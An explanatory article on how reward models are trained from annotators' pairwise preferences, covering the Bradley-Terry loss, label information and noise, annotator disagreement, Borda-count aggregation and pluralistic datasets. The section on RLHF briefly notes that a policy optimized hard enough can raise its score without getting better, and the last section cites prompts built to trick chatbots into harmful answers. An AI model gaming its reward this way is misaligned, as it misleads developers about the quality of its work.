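# What a Reward Model Learns from Annotators' Preferences, and How It Judges Unseen Prompts

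## What a reward model is and how it is trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how well the response answers the prompt. To train it, developers of AI chatbots have annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. After training on tens of thousands of these choices, the network can score responses that no annotator has seen. Developers then use the scores to train another network, the language model that talks to users, which is called the policy in this role.

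A reward model does the scoring instead of people mostly because there are too many responses to score. Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training a policy on scores, works by trial and error: the policy writes a response, receives a score, changes slightly and writes again. Each change leads to new responses that earlier judgments do not cover, so a person would have to rate every attempt. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, puts the price of a single piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt.

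Developers also can't write down a rule for a good answer. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. There is no answer key, but most readers will prefer one of the poems, and the method requires only that preference.

Three papers established the procedure. Christiano and colleagues used Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a network learned to predict their picks. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of human time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to text, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred its model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated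 human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to the prompts OpenAI's customers submitted, producing InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. Newer systems surpassed all these models long ago, but the way of fitting the reward model has barely changed.

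### From prompts to a score

InstructGPT is a convenient example because its developers documented each step. They first gathered about 33,000 prompts for the reward model from customers and annotators. Almost half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing. Language models then wrote four to nine responses to each prompt.

A team of about 40 contractors then ranked the responses to each prompt from best to worst. Each ranking was split into preference pairs, which consist of the prompt, two responses and a label showing which one the annotator ranked higher. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. These pairs overlap heavily, since each response appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the network overfitted (it learned the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones) within a single pass through the data. They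 solved this by keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same training step. Other developers instead ask annotators to choose between just two responses.

A reward model starts as a language model, usually one that already follows instructions. A language model turns text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer converts that list into a score for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers replace this last layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single number. The new layer usually uses the hidden state at the final token, where the network has processed the entire prompt and response. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the new layer's weights start out random, while the rest of the network keeps what it learned as a language model, which strongly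 influences how the reward model judges responses.

Reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). A reward model need not be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them, partly to save computing power and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

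The developers then train the network on the preference pairs, adjusting its weights until the responses annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. They usually make only one pass through the data, again to avoid overfitting. After training, the network can score any prompt and response in a single run, without an annotator.

### The formula behind the score

What exactly does "tend to score higher" mean? Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default objective for this kind of data. It supposes that each of two competing items has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score, the chance depends only on the difference between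 the two scores:

P(A chosen over B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference inside the brackets is the score margin. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

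Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. Some values show how it behaves:

| Score margin (A minus B) | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the annotator picks A | Loss if the annotator picks B |
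|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Take the row with a margin of 2, and say that A scores 2 and B scores 0. The reward model gives A an 88% chance, and the annotator picks B. Training now pushes B's score up and A's score down, each with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the outcome that did not happen, here 0.88. Suppose for simplicity that training could move the two scores directly, by half of that force. A would drop to 1.56 and B would rise to 0.44. The margin shrinks to 1.12 and A's predicted chance falls from 88% to 75%. Had the annotator picked A, as expected, the force would have been only 0.12 and A's chance would have crept up to 89%. So a surprising label moves the scores about seven times as far as an expected one. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes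 the force as largest when the two scores are close. That is a little off, since it keeps growing as the rejected response pulls ahead.)

A real network uses the same weights to score every response, so adjusting them to change the scores of two responses also shifts the scores of other responses to other prompts. This is how training on judgments of some responses produces scores for all of them.

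A surprising label may be a mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth like the answers in a mathematical dataset, because annotators work under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The loss does not account for such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues accounted for them by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random, reasoning that people keep making mistakes however large the gap in quality. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label also does not record which property of a response decided the annotator's choice.

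The formula uses only the margin between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a score of 3 is neither good nor bad by itself. Training would even allow a different constant to be added for every prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, conclude that in theory only score differences between responses to the same prompt are sure to mean anything. In practice, though, they found that a simple linear formula using only the prompt could account for roughly half of the variation in the average scores of a language model's responses. But scores can vary predictably with the topic and still not show which of two answers to different questions is better.

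Developers test the reward model on pairs held out of training. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the labelled winner gets the higher score. Random guessing would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the one left out. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new annotators, against 72.4% for those in the training groups. The annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even a predictor that always chose the majority's favourite could reach at most about 84%. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so a winner ahead by 0.01 counts as much as one ahead by 5.

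### What developers do with the score

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. What the policy maximises is not quite the bare score, however. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from:

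reward = r(x, y) − β log(probability of y under the policy / probability of y under the starting model)

The penalty is 0.69 β for a response that has become twice as probable as it was at the start, and developers choose β to control how far the policy can move from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single way of responding. It also keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. This matters because a policy optimized hard enough for the score can raise it without getting any better.

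Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy. The policy generates n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This requires generating n times as much text for each answer, but the reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt, which is what it was trained to do.

Developers also use the score to filter training data. In rejection sampling, the policy writes several responses to each prompt (10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring ones. They can keep the top response for every prompt or the top responses overall. In Lambert's worked example with five prompts, picking the best five overall takes two responses to one prompt and none to another. It also compares scores across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry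 loss doesn't train the reward model to do. Lambert recommends fine-tuning another copy of the policy on randomly chosen responses as a control. If the copy trained on top-scoring responses does no better, the reward model is adding nothing on those prompts.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to fit the policy itself to the preference pairs, using the same Bradley-Terry loss but no separate reward model. The score in that loss is the policy's implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the policy gives the response and the probability that a fixed reference model gives it.

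### Labels and other rewards in 2025 and 2026

AI models now often do the annotating. Lambert estimates that a judgment from a leading AI model costs less than one cent, at least a hundred times less than a person's. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that affect the whole dataset. His survey is strongest on open models, because he helped build several of them and the companies behind the leading closed models do not publish their full training methods.

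Developers vary in how they use human and AI preference data. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, used AI-made preference data for its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models. For Olmo 3, it took the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family. NVIDIA combines human preference data from the labelling company Scale AI with judgments from language models. Some researchers send the hard cases to people and the rest to an AI judge. Lambert reports that companies across the industry still regard human data as a major technical advantage, and he does not expect AI feedback ever to replace it completely.

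Developers have come to rely less on all kinds of learned rewards and more on rewards that a program can check. For example, code can check the policy's answer to a mathematics problem when the correct answer is known. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used this method in a small final stage of about 10,000 prompts, after preference training on about a million pairs. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method popular, was instead trained mostly through a long run of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Preference reward models were added at the end, alongside the checkable rewards, to improve its general behaviour. By 2026 developers were dividing training into more parts. For Kimi K3, they first trained nine specialist models and then trained one final model to imitate them all. DeepSeek V4 was made the same way, with more than ten specialists. Lambert now counts RLHF as one component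 of this larger process, most useful for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

Many ordinary tasks fall between problems with checkable answers and matters of taste. For these, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one particular prompt. If the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, one criterion is that the response contains exactly five. An AI judge checks the response against the list, and the result serves as the reward. Lambert considers it established that this method improves scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, among other skills.

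## What a set of comparisons can tell a model

Training a reward model is a form of lossy compression. It reduces tens of thousands of choices to one scoring rule that keeps the regularities in those choices and loses the rest. The amount of information in the choices limits what the rule can contain.

### Counting the bits

A label records whether the annotator chose A or B, so it carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to record a fair coin toss. A partly predictable label takes less on average, because a good code uses short codewords for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes. The number of bits needed for an outcome is the negative base-2 logarithm of its predicted probability. This is the Bradley-Terry loss in another unit, and dividing the loss by 0.693 converts it to bits. At a score margin of 2, where the reward model gives A an 88% chance, the label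 takes 0.18 bits if the annotator picks A and 3.07 bits if the annotator picks B. At a margin of 0, it takes one bit either way, the same as without the reward model.

Now take a reward model that predicts 73% of held-out labels correctly, which is about what InstructGPT's reward model managed. Suppose it is also calibrated, meaning that the outcomes to which it gives a 73% chance happen 73% of the time. If it gives every favourite that same 73% chance, the average cost of a label is

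−0.73 log₂ 0.73 − 0.27 log₂ 0.27 ≈ 0.84 bits

The saving is 0.16 bits per label, or about 16,000 bits for 100,000 comparisons. That is 2 kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text. A calibrated model with the same accuracy saves more if its confidence varies from pair to pair, so this is a minimum. In the extreme case, it predicts 46% of the labels with certainty and the other 54% at chance. Its accuracy is still 73%, but it saves 0.46 bits per label, or nearly 6 kilobytes in total.

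These figures are calculated rather than measured. They assume that the model is calibrated, that the responses appeared in random order (otherwise their position alone could help predict the labels), and that the 100,000 labels are as predictable as the held-out ones. The 84,000 bits that the model did not save may be noise, or they may contain patterns it missed. The saving also doesn't measure how much the network learned from the labels, because it might have predicted some of them before being trained on any. Even if every label carried a full bit, 100,000 of them would fill only 12.5 kilobytes, while the weights of a 6-billion-parameter network take up about 12 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most of what a reward model has learned about text must therefore come from its base model.

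### What a label leaves out

Suppose both answers to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose, and the annotator slightly prefers the more polite one. The label is the same as if the annotator had chosen a superb answer over a poor one. It doesn't record that both answers were bad, that the preference was slight, or that politeness was the reason for it.

Developers can ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response over another. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what the chatbots remember about a user, annotators chose from five options ranging from "A much better" to "B much better". A label with five options can carry up to 2.3 bits of information. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a way to train reward models on such graded labels.

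Annotators' reasons are harder to recover, even by asking for them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on the recruitment site Prolific compare AI responses and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. Shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The experiment shows that a written reason may have little to do with the choice it is supposed to explain. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, and it was partly a test of memory, because participants could not look back at the two responses side by side.

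### What no number of comparisons can settle

Some gaps would remain even with unlimited labels. One is the free constant for each prompt, mentioned earlier. Call it c(x), so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same number to the scores of both answers to a prompt leaves the margin between them unchanged, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same too. Suppose two answers to a tax question score 3 and 1, and two poems written for another prompt score 0 and −1. Adding 10 to both poems' scores puts the worse poem far above the better tax answer, but this doesn't conflict with any label in the dataset, because each label compares answers to the same prompt. The level of the poems' scores in a trained network comes from its starting weights and the details of training.

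This matters only for uses that depend on the missing constant. Best-of-n sampling doesn't depend on it, since it ranks responses to a single prompt. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general method by working out, for each kind of data, which reward functions would still fit after infinitely many observations. A reward function is partially identifiable if the data narrow down the candidates but leave more than one. The ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidates lead to the same result in the task at hand.

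When an agent acts step by step and collects reward along the way, people can compare whole sequences of its steps. If they make mistakes at the rates the Bradley-Terry model assumes, their choices determine the total reward of every reachable sequence, up to one constant added to all the totals. The choices don't determine how each total divides among the steps. For a chatbot, the sequence is a prompt followed by a response. Annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so their choices leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

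Annotators who never make mistakes reveal only how responses rank. Bradley-Terry annotators reveal more, because how often they make mistakes shows how far apart two responses' scores are. If 73% of them choose A over B, A scores 1 higher, and if 88% do, it scores 2 higher. These distances can determine which policy is better. Three responses ranked A, B, C could score 3, 2 and 0, or 3, 1 and 0. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5, which is worse than always writing B if B scores 2, but better if B scores 1.

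Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on infinite data and on the exact form of the noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast real preference datasets with Chatbot Arena, which ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in just one comparison, far too few to estimate its strength separately, so the network has to infer the strength from features that the response shares with others. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, margins estimated this way approach the true ones, provided that the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold and true quality varies smoothly with those features.

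Sun and colleagues also argue that developers don't need the margins, because a score only has to put responses in the right order to find the best one. One could then train an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won, looking at each separately, and use its output as the score. In more than 12,000 runs, with existing reward models in place of annotators, this generally matched or beat the Bradley-Terry model, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. But they tested the scores only by best-of-n sampling, where only the order matters. Reinforcement learning maximises an average score minus a penalty, so the margins affect the result, as they do with A, B and C above.

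Comparisons between responses to different prompts would determine the constants, because the constants no longer cancel. Sun and colleagues also simulated these comparisons, and the reward models trained on them improved substantially. But their simulated annotator scored every response on a common scale, whereas a person may have no settled opinion on whether an answer about tax is better than a wedding poem.

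### Agreement between annotators as a ceiling

Developers usually treat each label as a random draw from the population of annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this assumption as widespread and often unconscious. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A, the best prediction is A, and 30% of labels will contradict it. No improvement to the reward model can remove those errors, whether the minority was careless or wanted different qualities in an answer.

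Agreement rates show roughly where this ceiling lies. When a share p of annotators prefers A, two annotators drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 84% ceiling given earlier for InstructGPT's annotators assumes that every pair is equally contested. But the disagreement could also be concentrated. Annotators might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which gives the same 73% agreement and a ceiling of only 73%. The true ceiling lies somewhere between:

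| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling if disagreement is concentrated | Ceiling if all pairs are equally contested |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 75% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |

Measured agreement rates cover this whole range. Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpful and harmless answers, and participants in the swapping experiment matched its labels only 56.1% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), a comparison of preference datasets done at Apple and Stanford, cites 76% for summaries. Human annotators for *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, came close to 80% on 300 prompts, with ties allowed. The AI annotators in that study agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Such consistent labels are easier to predict, which raises the ceiling, but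 a bias shared by the AI annotators would also raise it.

People do not always agree with themselves, either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days, and they chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points. Still, the researchers considered the "slightly better" labels too inconsistent to use for testing models.

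A reward model with 72% pairwise accuracy may be close to the limit set by annotator disagreement, or it may be missing a good deal that annotators agree on. To tell which, developers need several labels per held-out pair rather than one, so that they can check the model's scores against the majority preference.

### Dataset size, label noise and the choice of pairs

Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets with between 30,000 and 200,000 examples, and found that the gain from doubling the data depended on the dataset. It was largest for SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, at 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling. Stiennon and colleagues had estimated 1.1% for their summaries. HH-RLHF was so repetitive that 10 to 25% of it was enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models across chat, safety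 and reasoning, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. In one case, a model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

Later work on a larger scale suggests the same. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pooled almost all the popular public preference datasets, but the resulting reward model did not beat one trained on the paper's own curated mixture. *WorldPM* (2025) used about 15 million pairs derived from votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. As the data grew, the loss of its 72-billion-parameter model kept falling on test questions with well-defined answers. There was no clear trend on subjective questions at any model size.

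Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a mathematical reason for the diminishing returns. They treat finding a good response as picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so each further step up takes many times more draws. Comparisons are what reveal which draw is best, and with M of them the improvement in true quality can't exceed

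σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of quality among responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They then trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them for best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts. The largest improvement each reward model could deliver followed the square root of log M closely. Between the smallest dataset and the largest, 500 times the size, that quantity rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the exact curve is less certain than its flatness. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

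Label noise reduces pairwise accuracy surprisingly little. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, their reward models kept between 79 and 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages overstate how much the models retained, since guessing already gives 50% accuracy, and a model that fell from 65% to chance would have kept 77% of its peak. But most of the models did far better than that, because random flips at this rate shrink the margin between two responses without changing their order. If developers flip a share q of labels at random, a response that annotators chose with probability p now wins with probability q + (1 − 2q)p. At q = 0.3, a response that won 88% of the time now wins 65% of the time, and the margin shrinks from 2 to about 0.6. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, predicted probabilities did move closer to 50% as they added noise.

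The information loss is much larger than the accuracy suggests. A label that would have carried a full bit carries at most 0.12 bits after 30% random flips. Wu measured the effect on margins by swapping labels in HH-RLHF. With 10% swapped, the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter model dropped by just 0.9 percentage points, a change that few developers would notice. Its average margin had halved by the time 16% were swapped. For a 2-billion-parameter model the halving point was 33%. (*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports that accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 84.3% to 75.7% at "50%" noise, but there half the labels were replaced by random ones, many of them right by luck. Swapping half the labels outright leaves nothing to learn.)

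Real mistakes aren't spread evenly. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu found that swapping 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when the swaps were on close calls, the pairs with the smallest margins, but left it largely intact when they were on the pairs with the largest margins. Aouad and colleagues also concentrated their noise on close calls, changing 33.6% of labels, and the relation between data and improvement still held. However, Wu reversed every close call, whereas Aouad and colleagues made them unreliable. Unreliable labels partly cancel out as the dataset grows, but a model trained on consistent errors learns the wrong preferences however many labels it sees.

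Developers can also choose which pairs to label. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of the two responses in each pair and trained some models only on dissimilar ones. This often helped the 350-million-parameter model and made little difference to the larger ones. Sun and colleagues found a stronger effect in simulation. They generated ten responses to each prompt and paired either the best with the worst or the two in the middle. The middle pairs often produced reward models that were useless for selecting responses. Randomly chosen pairs, which are typically used, had score differences almost as small as those of the middle pairs.

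Very unequal pairs also yield little information per label, because the better response almost always wins. Suppose two responses differ by an amount d in one feature, such as the level of detail, and each unit of that feature adds 1 to the true score. The information a label gives about the feature's weight (its Fisher information) is p(1 − p)d², where p is the chance that the better response wins. This is 0.06 at d = 0.5, where either response could easily win. It peaks at 0.44 when d is about 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time, then falls to 0.17 at d = 5, where the outcome is almost certain. Pairing a large model's answers with a much smaller model's, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, avoids close pairs but may produce many labels that a reward model could already have predicted.

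## How disagreeing annotators are merged into one score

Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair favour response A. Perhaps every annotator thinks A is better and some of them were careless. Or perhaps 70% want short answers, 30% want long ones, and nobody made a mistake. The Bradley-Terry loss can't tell these cases apart. Averaged over the labels, it is

−0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m)

where m is the score margin. This is smallest when σ(m) = 0.7, at a margin of about 0.85. Only the share of labels enters the formula, so a person with different needs has the same effect on the score as a slip of the mouse.

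### Carelessness and real disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to find out why annotators disagree. They used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair: MultiPref, with four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five for each of 12,000. Annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair:

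| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors in a response can divide annotators because some miss them and others don't mind them much. Most of the other causes of disagreement are differences in what people want. But the samples were small, and the researchers' own classifications agreed only moderately. If annotators split when one response is much longer, the split may also be attributed to length when the choices were really random. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people don't always make the same choice when they repeat a comparison.

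The reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on everyone's labels did not give contested pairs smaller margins than other pairs, though in principle they could have. The researchers measured how often a sharply contested pair had a smaller margin than a pair that wasn't, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 44 to 49% for their Bradley-Terry models, and 40% and 49% for two large public reward models from 2024. Even a perfectly fitted margin would be ambiguous, since it would be close to zero both when everyone finds two responses equally good and when half the annotators strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

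### Why the fitted score follows average win rates

With only two responses, the majority's favourite gets the higher score, but with three or more it may not. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when labels depend on hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate against the others. Hidden context is anything that affects the annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

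Say that 55% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. Their choices give these win rates:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

A beats both of the others head to head, but B has the highest sum and so gets the highest score.

The reason is visible in the condition for the smallest loss. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, the fitted scores must satisfy, for every response a,

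sum over all other responses c of [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a beats c)] = 0

The win rates that the model predicts for a response must add up to the same total as its real ones. A higher score raises all of a response's predicted win rates, so the response with the larger total must have the higher score. Solving the equations for the example gives B a score of 0.53, A a score of 0 and C a score of −0.99. The model then predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, although only 45% of annotators prefer B to A. It can't match all three real win rates because any two of the score differences determine the third. B scores higher than A because every annotator prefers B to C, while only a narrow majority prefers A to C.

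The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons, and a score that can take any value for each response independently. It also assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up, and the ranking can change if some pairs are more common. If annotators saw only A and B, A would win. In the example, A ranks first once the pair A–B is more than 4.5 times as common as each of the other two pairs. In practice, developers usually sample both responses from language models. The same algebra then gives a weighted average of a response's win rates, in which those against common kinds of answers count for more than those against rare ones.

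A real network also can't set each score separately, so the theorem describes a tendency rather than an exact result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting rules, notes another difference from elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but the possible responses are practically endless, and the policy that generates them changes as data come in.

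B looks like a decent compromise, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45%. A more serious problem than B winning is that win rates only count how many annotators prefer each response. A win rate shows how far apart two responses are only if the minority's choices are mistakes of the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If annotators disagree because they have different needs, the win rate doesn't measure how much either side cares.

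Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and -1 point to the other 80%. Its average value is 1.2 points, but 80% of the applicants prefer a response without it. Fitting scores to comparisons gives the same ranking as average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, but no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Asking people how much they care might help the low-income students, but it could also let the people with the most extreme preferences decide the outcome.

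Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 55% in the example falsely rank C above B, the sums become 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, so their favourite, A, wins.

### Whom PRISM and Community Alignment asked

Studying these differences requires knowing who preferred what. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people born in 75 countries to a survey of their backgrounds and values. It includes samples matched to the US and UK censuses by age, ethnicity and gender, though all participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. In late 2023, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about something they valued and two about something controversial where they lived. Abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict came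 up often. In the first turn, participants saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. In later turns, they rated two responses, both from the model they had liked best.

No model was the favourite of a majority of participants. The most popular model among US participants had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others. The responses came from older models, but better models don't remove the differences between people.

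PRISM's annotators can only express preferences that the responses they see allow. If all four responses to a grieving user are secular, the dataset can't show that some users would want a religious one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines this limitation through a survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using responses written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of them. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases. Asking it to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

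They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four responses in each turn of a conversation. The researchers wrote some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the others and all the later prompts. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM has only one person per prompt, so two participants' choices may differ because of what they asked rather than what they like.

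### Whose opinions reward models match

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested whether reward models favour some groups' opinions. She gave seven open reward models questions from PRISM and from OpinionQA, a collection of 493 US survey questions with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every answer option. For each question, she converted the scores into percentages totalling 100 and compared them with the percentages of people who chose each option. On her scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the greatest possible mismatch.

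The match with all PRISM respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, depending on the reward model. The choice of model affected the match more than the choice of group did, but the order of the groups was similar across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means that all models put the groups in the same order. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.42 for education and 0.3 for ethnicity. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

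The ordering is better evidence than the absolute numbers. A reward model with small margins produces nearly equal shares for all options, which may resemble a divided public without reflecting anyone's opinions. Choosing a survey answer is also very different from judging a chatbot's response. Elle collected most of the results in the third quarter of 2024, so they may not hold for newer reward models.

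### Predicting a distribution of scores

One alternative is for the reward model to return a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues train it to output two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe how the score varies with the hidden context. The chance that A beats B is then

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If A's mean is 1 higher, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. Training minimises the same kind of loss as before. A second version divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each.

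Developers can then rank responses by a low percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean. For example, if a harmful but useful answer has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and a refusal has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the harmful answer ranks higher by mean. At the first percentile, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, the refusal ranks higher, with a score of −0.2 against −2.7.

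The researchers tried this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, an ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The version of the new model that uses fixed steps cut this to 13.4% when it ranked responses by the first percentile of their predicted scores, though accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without the low percentile, the new model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from ranking by the low percentile rather than from predicting a distribution.

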